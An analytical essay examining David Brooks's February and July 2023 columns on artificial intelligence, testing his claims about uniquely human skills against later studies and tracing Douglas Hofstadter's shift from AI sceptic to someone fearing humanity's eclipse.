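# David Brooks's 2023 columns on AI and human eclipse

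## February 2023: the skills Brooks said AI would not replicate

David Brooks is an American journalist who wrote an opinion column for the New York Times for twenty-two years. He began it in 2003, according to the biography at Life Stories, and has since moved to the Atlantic and Yale University, according to his contributor page at Comment, *David Brooks*. Most of his books are about character, emotion and social life. In 2023 he wrote two columns about artificial intelligence, one in February and one in July. The July headline, "'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'", quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose change of mind prompted the column, and is not Brooks's own forecast. Brooks wrote that Hofstadter had "not fully converted" him. His February column, *In the Age of A.I., Major in Being Human*, had made nearly the opposite forecast. In it, he told college students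 to look for classes that would give them "the skills that machines will not replicate".

The systems were new to most of his readers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about nine weeks before the February column. It let anyone type a request into a chat window and get fluent prose from a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The only text system the column discussed by name was GPT-3, an older OpenAI model from 2020. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model that passed a bar examination for lawyers. By the time of the July column, the best available system was a generation newer than anything Brooks could have tried in February.

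### From a lifeless picture to six skills

Brooks starts with an AI-made image that took a first prize at the Colorado State Fair in the summer of 2022. It looked to him like a view from the back of an opera stage, with three singers facing a vast fantasy palace. He thought it cool at first glance and, a second later, "kind of lifeless". L.M. Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, had reacted the same way. The closer he looked, the more his experience of the image "began to devolve rather than deepen".

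Brooks writes that AI art and prose are often bland and vague because they lack "a humanistic core", with no person's passion, pain, longings or experience behind them. From this he predicts that AI will take over much mental work and so push people to rely on the talents "that only humans possess". He suggests that AI's main importance may be that it reveals what those talents are.

The argument is weak where it moves from cause to forecast. Judges had given the picture a prize, so its lifelessness was not obvious to everyone, and what AI produced in 2022 is thin evidence about what later systems would produce. Brooks also hedges his observations ("often", "probably") more than his conclusion. The subheading that ran with *In the Age of A.I., Major in Being Human* (2023) had no hedge: "How to acquire the skills no machine can have."

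Brooks advised avoiding classes that teach "impersonal, linear, generalized" thinking, at which AI "will crush you", and seeking out classes that build six skills. His list mixes two kinds of claim. Performance claims are about what AI can do, and anyone can check them by testing its output. Inner-life claims are about whether AI has such things as experience, feeling or desire, which output alone does not settle.

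| Skill | Brooks's ground for thinking it human | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct personal voice | AI often produces impersonal, bureaucratic prose | Performance |
| Presentation skills | AI seems unlikely to give a good speech, connect with an audience or run a lively gathering | Performance, though partly a matter of being there in person |
| A childlike talent for creativity | AI swings between the banal and the nonsensical | Performance |
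| Unusual worldviews | A machine that predicts the next word favours the conventional | Performance |
| Empathy | Machines grasp patterns across populations better than the individual | Performance as Brooks words it; inner-life if empathy means sharing a feeling |
| Situational awareness | A feel for when to break the rules comes from a life lived, and sits partly in the body | Mixed: the decisions are testable, the felt sense is not |

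Brooks quotes other people on two of the skills. For creativity, he quotes Alison Gopnik, a psychologist known for her work on children's minds, who observed that GPT-3 "tends to veer from the banal to the completely nonsensical", whereas children find a "sweet spot between the obvious and the crazy". She argues that children explore and invent theories, while a machine absorbs data. Brooks turned her observation about one model into advice for a whole career. For presentation, he quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected the new bots to favour extroverts, because people would have to keep showing that they were more than "one of them". Cowen's point is about what other people will reward, so it could hold even if a bot gave excellent speeches.

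Most of the list is about what AI can't do, but Brooks's reason for it is that AI has no inner life. He uses that lack to explain a fault in AI's output, and he expects the fault to last because the lack will. But AI prose could stop being bland and still have no experience behind it, in which case he would be right about the inner life and wrong about the skills.

### Voice, creativity and empathy under test

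*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) comes closest to testing Brooks's claim about voice. The study compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with three AI models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and judged both the quality of the writing and its closeness to the author's style. The readers were 516 college-educated members of the public and, as experts, the 28 writers, who never judged their own work.

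When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the experts shared Brooks's complaint. Their odds ratio for choosing the AI passage was 0.13 on quality and 0.16 on style, where 1 means no preference and anything lower favours the human. General readers already favoured the AI passages on quality, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on one author's complete works at a time, and the experts came to prefer the AI passages. The estimated chance of an expert choosing the AI passage was 74% for style and 58% for quality; for general readers it was 80% and 70%. An AI detector that had caught 97% of the earlier AI passages flagged 3% of the new ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

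So the impersonal prose that Brooks disliked was a real fault of the standard product, but it was cheap to remove. The experiment did not test everything he asked of students. He wanted them to read George Orwell and Joan Didion to craft a voice of their own, whereas the fine-tuned model borrowed an existing voice, as the experiment also required its human rivals to do. Short extracts also favor AI because they do not require sustained coherence, an objection that FlowingData (2026), a website about statistics, raised to a similar quiz in the New York Times.

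A team at Villanova University also tested whole short stories on 1,682 readers, using three by human authors and three versions that AI had generated from them, the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Readers could not tell which were which, according to the news agency dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). They found the AI versions more engaging but valued work more when they believed a human had written it, CNN Indonesia reported in *Studi* (2026). Because the AI reworked human stories, the result is stronger evidence that it can tell a story than that it can invent one.

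Invention is harder to measure, and the largest comparison used software for scoring rather than blinded readers. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, asked people and models to list ten words as different in meaning as possible. The software estimated how far apart each pair of words was in meaning, based on which other words appear near them in large bodies of text, and averaged the distances. GPT-4 and several other models released up to June 2025 scored above the average for 100,000 people. The more creative half of the people still outscored every model tested.

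The models also repeated words across lists. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "ocean" in more than 90% of those from its successor, GPT-4-turbo, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of human lists. Raising the setting that controls randomness made GPT-4's lists more varied and brought its mean score above 72% of human scores.

There is a good case that the task measures the wrong thing. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that language models scored lower on it than two baselines with no creative ability, because the task rewards novelty and ignores whether an answer is appropriate. They built a version that counts novelty only relative to a context the words must fit, which nearly measures Gopnik's sweet spot. Smaller models often did best on that version, while advanced ones gave more fitting but less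 novel answers. If that is right, the models have gone from the nonsense Gopnik saw in GPT-3 to answers that are too obvious. Making them larger may not be enough to fix this. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models and found diminishing gains as the models grew, both on the word task and on summaries of film plots. The evidence supports Brooks's claim better here than on voice, though listing ten unrelated words is a poor test of the ability to produce a theory or a novel.

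Brooks's prediction fares worst on empathy. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared how GPT-4 and trained volunteers on a Toronto crisis line replied to ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. The 126 people who read the replies without labels preferred the AI's 74% of the time. Another 121, who knew the source of each reply, preferred the AI's 62% of the time. These judges were onlookers, not the people in distress, and they read single written replies from a model of early 2024. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants rated how far the replies made them feel heard, and AI scored 5.43 to human experts' 4.15.

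But Brooks's claim was about the "unique individual right in front of you", and a high rating is weaker evidence on that point than it looks. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI. They then broke 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones into tactics such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling and giving advice. Most AI replies followed a single template, in which the writer restates the problem, validates the feeling and moves on to advice or information, with a few optional extras. The template matched 83–90% of the AI replies in their main sample and 60–83% in a held-out one. Human replies varied more, and some drew on the writer's own troubles, which the models in the first of the two samples never did. A good paraphrase does require attention to what the person wrote,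 but readers are giving high ratings to largely formulaic replies, and those ratings cannot show that the sender has understood anyone in particular.

These scores also cannot show whether a model feels anything. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong says human empathy builds a relationship, so a person who gives help can later ask for it. Giving empathy also takes a person time and effort, which a chatbot does not have to spend. People seem to care about this, since their ratings usually drop once they learn that a machine wrote the reply, although *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports no such drop.

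Writers made a similar move when they learned that they had preferred the machine's writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the experts from what appears to be the same voice experiment. They found that the experts now located the point of writing in the process and intention behind it rather than in the quality of the page. The experts had retreated from a claim about performance to a claim about inner life. Brooks could do the same, but he would have to give up part of his argument, because he had told students that these skills would be worth more in an age of AI. A skill valued for its human origin is worth more only where people know that origin and care about it.

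### An older position and its first readers

Brooks held this view years before ChatGPT. In *What the computers cannot do* (2014), a reprint of his New York Times column "What Machines Can't Do", he wrote that computers would devalue good memory, straight-A study and rule-following. He expected enthusiasm, long-range discipline and a grasp of essences to be rewarded instead. A child can pretend to be a dog, he wrote, but computers struggle to find the essence of "I" and of "dog" and blend them, and he described creativity as smashing two such essences together. (In July 2023, Hofstadter would tell him that AI had begun to show this ability to find the essence of a situation.) Later in 2014, in the column reprinted as Business Standard's *Our machine masters*, he wrote more bluntly that machines "cannot beat us" at forming attachments, having imaginative breakthroughs or developing moral sentiments.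 He also stated the principle behind these lists, that what machines and other animals can't do shapes human identity. Such a definition has to shrink whenever machines improve, and Brooks had by then already conceded chess, quiz shows and mathematics to them.

The 2023 entry on empathy fits poorly with an earlier column. In *How artificial intelligence can save your life*, Brooks (2019) reported with some enthusiasm that software could detect depression from a person's voice or Instagram photographs, in one study more accurately than general practitioners. He foresaw strangers able to understand "the most intimate details of our emotional life". Detecting depression is a narrower ability than understanding a person, but Brooks had still credited machines with insight into individuals that doctors lacked, four years before he described such insight as something only humans have.

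Educators and religious writers welcomed the February column. Covenant College, a Christian liberal arts college, said in *Brooks on A.I. and Being Human* that it already taught all six skills, and asked what worldview could now be more unusual than a biblical one. Mind Matters' *What Can't A.I. Do?* described the skills as traits that AI "will forever fail to embody", a stronger claim than Brooks made for most of the six. The Association for Psychological Science reposted the opening of the column, and a member recommended the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's *In Defense of the Human Being* underneath. *In The Age of AI, Major In Being Human*, an issue of the newsletter Education & Catastrophe that borrowed Brooks's title, was somewhat more doubtful. Its list of ways in which AI is superior to people included the ability to "combine far-flung concepts in unexpected ways", which is very close to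 what Brooks had meant by creativity in 2014.

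## Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter is a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University. He became known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about how the lifeless parts of a brain could give rise to a self. The book drew many people into AI research, but Hofstadter himself gradually moved to the margins of the field. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) excerpts a profile from the same year in which the journalist James Somers wrote, "AI changed, and Hofstadter didn't change with it". Hofstadter wanted to know what thinking is, while most researchers wanted machines that performed well by any method.

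Hofstadter held that thinking is analogy-making. A thinker ignores most of the detail in a situation, finds its essence and so sees it as another case of something familiar. People do this when they recognise a letter A in a strange typeface, or when they hear a remark as "sour grapes", an example in Brooks's July column. Hofstadter also invented puzzles to isolate the skill. In one, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what xyz should change to. No letter follows z, so the solver has to decide what the first change essentially was. One elegant answer is wyz, which treats xyz as a mirror image of abc and so moves the first letter back instead of the last letter forward.

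Hofstadter never thought a humanlike mind was beyond machines in principle. He regards the brain as a very complicated machine and calls it "facile nonsense" to say that silicon is the wrong stuff for meaning. But he expected anything even remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years. His confidence therefore depended on what machines could do, so better machines could overturn it.

### Google Translate and GPT-3

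In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an Atlantic essay that Brooks says in *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed* had made him happy, Hofstadter tested whether the program could translate without understanding. One test sentence described a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture" and lost the distinction between his and hers. When Hofstadter wrote a French version that spelled out whose car was whose, the program translated every item back into English as "his own". In a German passage about universities that shut women out, it missed the feminine ending on the word for scholars, and so missed the meaning of the sentence.

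Hofstadter argued that the program connected words to other words and never to ideas, and that more data would not help. Machines would translate admirably, he thought, only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he believed was "extremely far away". Brooks's February argument has the same structure. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog post by an admirer, accepted much of the criticism but objected that what matters is whether a translation is good, not whether the machine produces it as a person would. That objection does not answer Hofstadter's claim about understanding, but it does bear on his forecast, which a good translation by an unfeeling program would refute.

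Hofstadter wrote that the thought of machines replacing human translators "frightens and revolts me", and he acknowledged that he had tested the program partly hoping to be reassured.

By 2022 Hofstadter had turned his criticism to GPT-3. In his Economist essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he described how he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it absurd questions. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered toast and fruit. It gave the record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea.

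Trick questions are good at exposing false confidence, but they are weaker evidence that a model has no concepts, since it may answer a question that it could reject if asked to. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, one reader who informally checked a few of the same questions reported that GPT-4 got some right, and recalled thinking that GPT-3 could have done so with better prompts. Hofstadter had ended his essay by saying that machine consciousness was at least decades away, but he asked readers not to hold him to it because the world was changing faster than he had expected.

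### From meaning to consciousness

A year later he had largely abandoned the claim that there was nothing behind the words. He explained why in *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview for Amy Jo Kim's podcast Getting2Alpha that came out on 29 June 2023.

Hofstadter's argument began with a program he had written in the mid-1960s, which built grammatical sentences out of randomly chosen words. Some of them sounded fairly meaningful, and he wondered what they lacked that his own sentences had. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently and consistently over a long time. The words in his program tracked nothing, but he now thought the new chatbots' words tracked things in the world "a great deal". The chatbots still produced nonsense, such as ChatGPT's supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (if n is 1, the number is 4), though less often than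 before.

Hofstadter then reasoned that if the symbols have meaning, there are ideas behind them; if there are ideas, there is thinking; and if there is thinking, there is "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said that we do not know where we are on it. An automated voice on a pharmacy's telephone line gave him no sense that anyone was there, but with GPT-4 he felt there was "something more there that merits the word I".

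The starting point is easier to defend than it may look. A critic can say that a language model learns only from text, so its words track other words, as Hofstadter himself had said of Google Translate. But people wrote most of that text about the world, and a system that predicts it well will pick up much of the world's order indirectly. Gödel's proof, the centrepiece of Hofstadter's first book, relies on similarly indirect meaning. Its numbers can stand for formulas because the relations among the numbers match those among the formulas.

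The step from meaning to ideas is weaker. A railway departures board can track trains coherently and consistently for years, but nobody credits it with ideas. Hofstadter presumably meant something richer, such as words that a system can recombine to fit new situations. In that case, the flexibility matters more than the tracking, and he did not say how much flexibility would be enough.

The step from thinking to consciousness is the weakest, and the best objections to it come from Hofstadter's own earlier work. He had written in the Economist that even a system with flexible concepts, able to recognise an absurd question, would not be conscious. It would also have to know its own behaviour, strengths and weaknesses as well as a person knows theirs. He calls this self-knowledge a "strange loop", and he gave Kim no evidence that GPT-4 had acquired it. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*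 he had also described the images and memories that come to him as he translates, most of which he said are unconscious. If so much human thought happens outside awareness, a machine could think without being aware of anything. He could answer that "some degree" of consciousness is a very low bar, but then his conclusion would mean very little. Better output from GPT-4 supports his claim about its performance but not his claim about its inner life.

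### Why he feared eclipse

These objections do not refute Hofstadter's fear of eclipse, because a machine could far surpass people without feeling anything. He told Kim that a task that took him an hour might take GPT-4 a second. He also supposed that such systems had a million or a billion times his knowledge, though he plainly did not mean these figures as measurements. Speed and knowledge are not the same as intelligence, as search engines show. He granted that the systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people.

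Hofstadter's argument therefore rests mostly on the rate of improvement. He had watched machines beat the world chess champion, then some of the best Go players, and then learn to translate, answer hard questions and write poetry. This progress is strong evidence that his old estimate of hundreds of years was wrong, but weak evidence for any particular new estimate. He didn't claim to have one. Part of him said five years (2028, counting from the interview), part of him said twenty (2043), and part of him had no idea. The speed was part of what frightened him. If people handed over to their successors across hundreds of years, he said, "that might be okay".

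The design of the networks behind chatbots also unsettled Hofstadter. They are feed-forward, which means that signals pass through them only from input to output. He had argued for decades that loops make a self, and he told Kim he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a one-way network. He concluded that he had been naive and that the human mind might be less complex than he had imagined.

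Hofstadter's description is accurate for a single pass through the network. But a chatbot writes by running the network repeatedly, each time adding the text it just produced to the input. This is a kind of loop, though much simpler than the self-knowledge he had in mind. The success of these models therefore challenges his theory less than he suggested, at least until someone shows that they have selves.

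Hofstadter expected AI to eclipse humanity, but said it was unclear whether AI would destroy it, an outcome he called "certainly conceivable". He thought people would become a very small phenomenon beside something as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches. Press coverage blurred the difference between eclipse and extinction. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) put him "on the side of the AI doomers" and reported that he felt humanity would soon be "rightfully obsolete". Hofstadter was more hesitant than that, saying he did not want to call people deserving of eclipse, but "it almost feels that way".

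### An older fear

Anyone who knew Hofstadter only from his essays had reason to find the interview startling, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, once his doctoral student, did not. *Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2019), her book for general readers, opens with a prologue called "Terrified", about a meeting at Google in May 2014 where Hofstadter told about twenty engineers that he was terrified by what they were doing.

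Hofstadter's first doubts had come from chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that a program would need general intelligence to beat every human player. Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2014 Hofstadter had admitted that he had been "dead wrong". He was more shaken by EMI, a program that wrote a mazurka in the style of Chopin. He had a pianist play it alongside a genuine Chopin mazurka at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the faculty mistook the program's piece for the real one.

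At that time he feared that the mind would turn out to be easy to reproduce. If a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's, he told Mitchell, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. The engineers were unmoved, and Mitchell came away puzzled. But Hofstadter was also already worried that machines would overtake people. He strongly doubted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity, in which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence, yet he could imagine people being "left in the dust". He used the same phrase to Kim nine years later. He therefore had this fear long before GPT-4, which changed his estimate of how soon it might come true.

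Hofstadter was still expressing some of his scepticism around the time of the interview. A week before it appeared, Hofstadter (2023) wrote in *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University* that he was dismayed that a university would encourage people to use chatbots in place of their own intellects. On 8 July, nine days after the interview, the Atlantic published a harsher essay. A reader of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote the book, and Hofstadter reproduced the result to criticise it. He called it "a travesty from top to bottom" (quoted in The Decoder) and described the chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed". He wrote that such systems had never had a single experience of the world outside text, and that treating them as reliable authorities would undermine the nature of truth.

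The essay and the interview are partly compatible. In the essay Hofstadter judges what GPT-4 could do that summer, while in the interview he talks mostly about where such systems were heading. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), a reader's notes on the essay, records that even there he calls language models "repellent and threatening to humanity". But he also describes a system that chats "randomly", which contradicts the first step in his reasoning, that its words track the world. Hofstadter seems to have held both views at once that summer, and someone who had read only the essay would hardly have expected what he said in the interview.

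His 2025 remarks show the same tension. In June he told the science journalist John Horgan, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), that AI as a whole still scared him. Asked about the Singularity, he now called it "very possible" but would give no time frame. He recalled an essay he had written in about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us". He had later changed the year to 2093 and was now wondering about 2033.

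In July, however, Hofstadter was sceptical of chatbots' claims to be conscious. Dozens of strangers had emailed him passages containing such claims, and he let the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publish one of his replies. In the letter, which appears in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he saw nothing in the passages that "resembles genuine reflection, genuine thinking". He suspected that the models were recycling science fiction. Being an "I", he wrote, means having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. That is a far stricter test than the one he had applied in 2023, when fluent and sensible text was enough to make him start considering whether the models were conscious.

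Hofstadter was more willing to say that AI systems think when he spoke to James Somers for the New Yorker that autumn. In *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, Somers (2025) calls GPT-4 Hofstadter's "conversion moment" and suggests why it might have impressed a theorist of analogy. A language model stores each word as a long list of numbers, which makes analogy a kind of arithmetic. If you subtract the numbers for France from those for Paris and add those for Italy, the nearest word is Rome. Hofstadter told Somers that the systems do things "very much like thinking", and that one could say they are thinking, "just in a somewhat alien way". Together with the July letter, this suggests that he now accepts the chain as far as thinking but not the last step, although he has not put it that way.

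Hofstadter sounded disappointed and frightened, though Somers had expected him to be excited that researchers might have found the mechanical account of thought he had once hoped for. Hofstadter said the research had confirmed many of his ideas but also took away from "the beauty of what humanity is". The mechanism of creativity had been his holy grail when he was young, he said, "but now I want it to remain a mystery."

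## July 2023: what Brooks conceded, what he kept, and how readers responded

Brooks opened his column of 13 July 2023 with the Hofstadter of 2018. He had recently come across the essay on Google Translate, and it made him happy, because a scientist he admired was defending a view he had been coming to himself. Over the past few months, he wrote in *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*, he had become an "A.I. limitationist". He thought AI would be an amazing tool for tutoring children or summarising meetings but "no match for human intelligence". (He had in fact published much the same view in 2014.)

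Brooks said that AI had no understanding, self-awareness, concepts, emotions, desires, body or tacit knowledge, that it was not sentient, and that it was bad at causal thinking. He took this as good news and predicted on that basis that AI would resemble earlier information revolutions. He did not expect it to replace people, cause massive social disruption, or wake up one day wanting to conquer the world.

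Then Brooks saw the headline "Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & A.I. Risk" in an AI newsletter. The wording came almost unchanged from LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI and reasoning. A pseudonymous writer known as Gwern had posted excerpts from the podcast there, using GPT-4 to clean up the transcript, under the title *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk?* The newsletter dropped the question mark. Three days before the column, Romero (2023) listed Hofstadter's "mixed comments on ChatGPT and GPT-4" in another newsletter, *What You May Have Missed #35*. "Mixed" was more accurate, since Hofstadter had just published a hostile essay on GPT-4 in the Atlantic, which Brooks does not mention.

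Brooks followed the newsletter's link and heard Hofstadter describe the trauma of losing core beliefs, "especially when you think that human beings are soon going to be eclipsed". The last eight words became the Times headline. The headline represents Hofstadter fairly, because he repeated the forecast later in the interview. But Hofstadter also admitted, according to the transcript, that he did not know what he meant by "soon", and Brooks left that out.

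### The telephone call

Brooks called Hofstadter to ask what was going on. Hofstadter said that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of" him and that he felt jittery almost every moment of the day, unless reading, drawing or friends distracted him.

Hofstadter then gave his reasons. He puts analogy at the core of intelligence, and Brooks gives an example of the kind he means. If you tell a columnist that you didn't read his column, and he replies that he never wanted you to read it anyway, you think of sour grapes. Hofstadter also holds that consciousness comes in degrees, with more in a dog than in a bee and more in an adult than in an infant, so a machine might have a little.

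| Step in Hofstadter's argument | Brooks's response |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a situation, mostly through analogy | Accepts it and supplies the example |
| AI could not do this reliably two years ago and now does it all the time | Does not dispute it |
| A system that does this sensibly understands and thinks | Disputes it: the bots are "piggybacking on human thought" |
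| Whatever thinks is conscious to some degree | Gives no separate reply, but still sees "inanimate tools" |
| Artificial brains need not fit inside a skull, and they are improving fast while human intelligence is not | Gives no reply |

Brooks therefore objects only to the step from performing a kind of thinking to really thinking. He argued on the phone that people start building models of the world as babies, out of delight, loss and moral failure. Much of the resulting wisdom stays unconscious, and some of it is expressed in language. AI trains on that language without going through the "emotion-drenched process of learning" that produced it.

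This is an argument about where an ability came from, and a second-hand ability may still be a real one. Most of what an educated person knows about ancient Rome or the inside of the sun also came from other people's sentences. In 2018 Hofstadter had argued that good translation needs human experience, and the blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* replied that its author could translate a passage about war without having been in one. Brooks could answer that such a translator has felt other kinds of fear and can draw on them, while a language model has no such experience to draw on. That difference is real, and it is a good reason to expect a machine's understanding to be unlike a person's, but a much weaker reason to say that the machine has none. If thought requires lived experience, there should be intellectual problems that a machine fails because it lacks that experience, and Brooks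 does not name one.

Brooks also draws support from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had written in April 2023 that AI is best understood as "an innovative form of social collaboration". Brooks reports him as arguing that it is not "the invention of a new mind". Both phrases are Lanier's, but he claims less in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.* than Brooks suggests. Lanier says his position on friends who are waiting for a deeper intelligence to appear is "not that they are wrong but that we can't be sure". He calls treating AI as a tool the most pragmatic choice, and writes that a model like GPT-4 "can be thought of" as revealing hidden agreements among the things people have made.

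Lanier has a practical reason for describing the software as a mash-up of human work, something like a much larger Wikipedia. People who see it that way may insist on tracing which writers and artists shaped a given output, and on crediting or paying them. He calls this data dignity. TechCentral.ie, describing a later interview, presents the idea as a reframing after which "technically, nothing changes". Brooks turned Lanier's recommendation about how to classify the software into a statement about what it is. Lanier also does not share the comfort Brooks drew from the limitationist view. He warns that people could design and operate their new tools badly enough to cause their own extinction.

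In Brooks's paraphrase, Hofstadter answers that if AI cogently solves intellectual problems, "then who are you to say it's not thinking?" This shifts the burden of proof without proving anything, and Hofstadter's own earlier reasoning suggests a good reply. In an essay that Gwern quotes in the LessWrong discussion, Hofstadter concluded from Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion that chess was "more mechanical than we had realized", not that Deep Blue could think. Brooks could have argued that recognising sour grapes is also more mechanical than we had realised.

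That reply gets harder to defend each time someone uses it, though. Hofstadter held that thinking is finding essences through analogy, which he never held about chess. If a machine can find essences mechanically too, the word "thinking" can refer to little except what it feels like to do it. The two men differ here because Hofstadter in 2023 sees thinking as something a system does, with some consciousness accompanying it, while Brooks sees it as also something a person has to have lived through.

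Hofstadter's remarks about skulls and the speed of improvement concern a separate question, whether AI will eclipse people. They don't settle it, because a larger brain is not necessarily cleverer and fast progress can slow down. But Brooks's objection does not apply to them, since a machine could surpass people without having lived through anything. Brooks therefore offered no argument against Hofstadter on the claim in his own headline, and he admitted that Hofstadter's argument was "hard to dismiss".

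### What Brooks still believed

Brooks concludes, "I think I still believe this limitationist view", but admits that he believes it "a lot less fervently" than he had the week before. He concedes that "maybe" AI combines human thought in ways that are "genuinely creative" and produce new categories. He also allows that "perhaps" a machine that encounters the world mostly through language thinks in a radically different way from an embodied person, yet has an intelligence that is in some ways superior.

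In February, Brooks had listed creativity among six skills that students should build because machines would not have them. By July he was prepared to believe that machines might be creative. The July column also lists causal thinking among AI's weaknesses at the start, but Brooks does not return to it after describing the call. From then on he defends experience, emotion and the wisdom that comes from them. These remaining claims are about inner life, and no improvement in what AI produces could refute them.

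Brooks's claim in July was much narrower and more tentative than the one he had made in February, when he wrote of "the skills that machines will not replicate". He now wrote that he wanted to build a wall around a "sacred region", the mostly hidden part of the mind from which emotions, inspiration and desires come, and to say that it will never be "replicated by machine". He presented this wish as a reaction to uncertainty, which makes him "defensive and assertive".

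Better chatbots wouldn't weaken a defence of this kind, but the defence can't support the forecasts at the start of the column. A publisher can replace a translator with a system that translates well, even if the system has none of the translator's life experience. Whether AI replaces people or disrupts society therefore depends mainly on how well it performs, and Brooks was now much less sure about that. His forecast that AI will not want to conquer the world has more to do with inner life, but a system can pursue a goal that somebody has given it without wanting anything. Brooks doesn't say in the column which of these forecasts he still held.

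Brooks ends the column in what he calls "radical uncertainty" about where humanity is going and what being human is. He writes that he had lived with it since the release of "ChatGPT 3", by which he presumably meant ChatGPT. As he tries to wall off the human core, he imagines a technologist whispering that it is "just neural nets all the way down". He finds some technologists oddly calm about this, and is glad that Hofstadter, at least, is "enough of a humanist to be horrified".

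But Hofstadter agrees with the whisperer. He had told Amy Jo Kim on the podcast that human creativity comes only from the brain's hardware, "which is neural nets". He differs from the technologists in how he feels about this, and Brooks gives that feeling much weight.

### Changing one's mind because an expert did

Brooks says that two kinds of event keep upsetting his picture of AI: machines perform a new task, or "an authority figure changes his or her mind". What set off this column was a change of mind. He reports no test of his own, although he could have typed the sour-grapes exchange into ChatGPT in a minute. (A correct answer would have proved little, because the phrase is common and the model must have read many explanations of it. A situation with no stock name would have made a better test.)

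Brooks explains why Hofstadter's view moved him. When technology executives predicted human-level AI, he would silently conclude that they knew technology but not how deep the human mind is. He could not say that of Hofstadter, who understood the mind "as well as anybody". This is a reasonable filter, but comparing minds with machines also requires understanding machines, and Hofstadter had told Kim that the success of one-way networks showed his own naivety.

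An expert's reversal is good evidence for the new view if it would have been unlikely were that view false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots think, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a firm sceptic has a 60% chance of converting if they do think and a 20% chance if they only seem to. The conversion is three times as likely if chatbots think, so the reader's odds should rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Now suppose the sceptic has feared this outcome for years, and would have a 40% chance of converting even if chatbots only seemed to think. The odds then rise only to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Hofstadter's history affects how much weight his reversal deserves.

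Gwern pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that Hofstadter had been voicing these fears in private since at least 2014, while his published essays stayed dismissive. Brooks's column doesn't mention this, so its readers would have thought Hofstadter's change of mind more sudden than it was. But the 2018 essay that made Brooks happy hinted at these fears, because Hofstadter admitted in it that he had tested the program partly for reassurance. A test by someone who hopes for a particular result is weaker evidence for that result, so the essay should have comforted Brooks less than it did, and the reversal should then have shaken him less.

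Hofstadter's fear is not a strong reason to discount his conclusion that machines were about to overtake people. He had been frightened for nine years before he reached it in 2023, so fear alone does not explain the change. He also hated the conclusion, and people are usually slow to accept what makes them miserable, although frightened people sometimes overrate what they fear.

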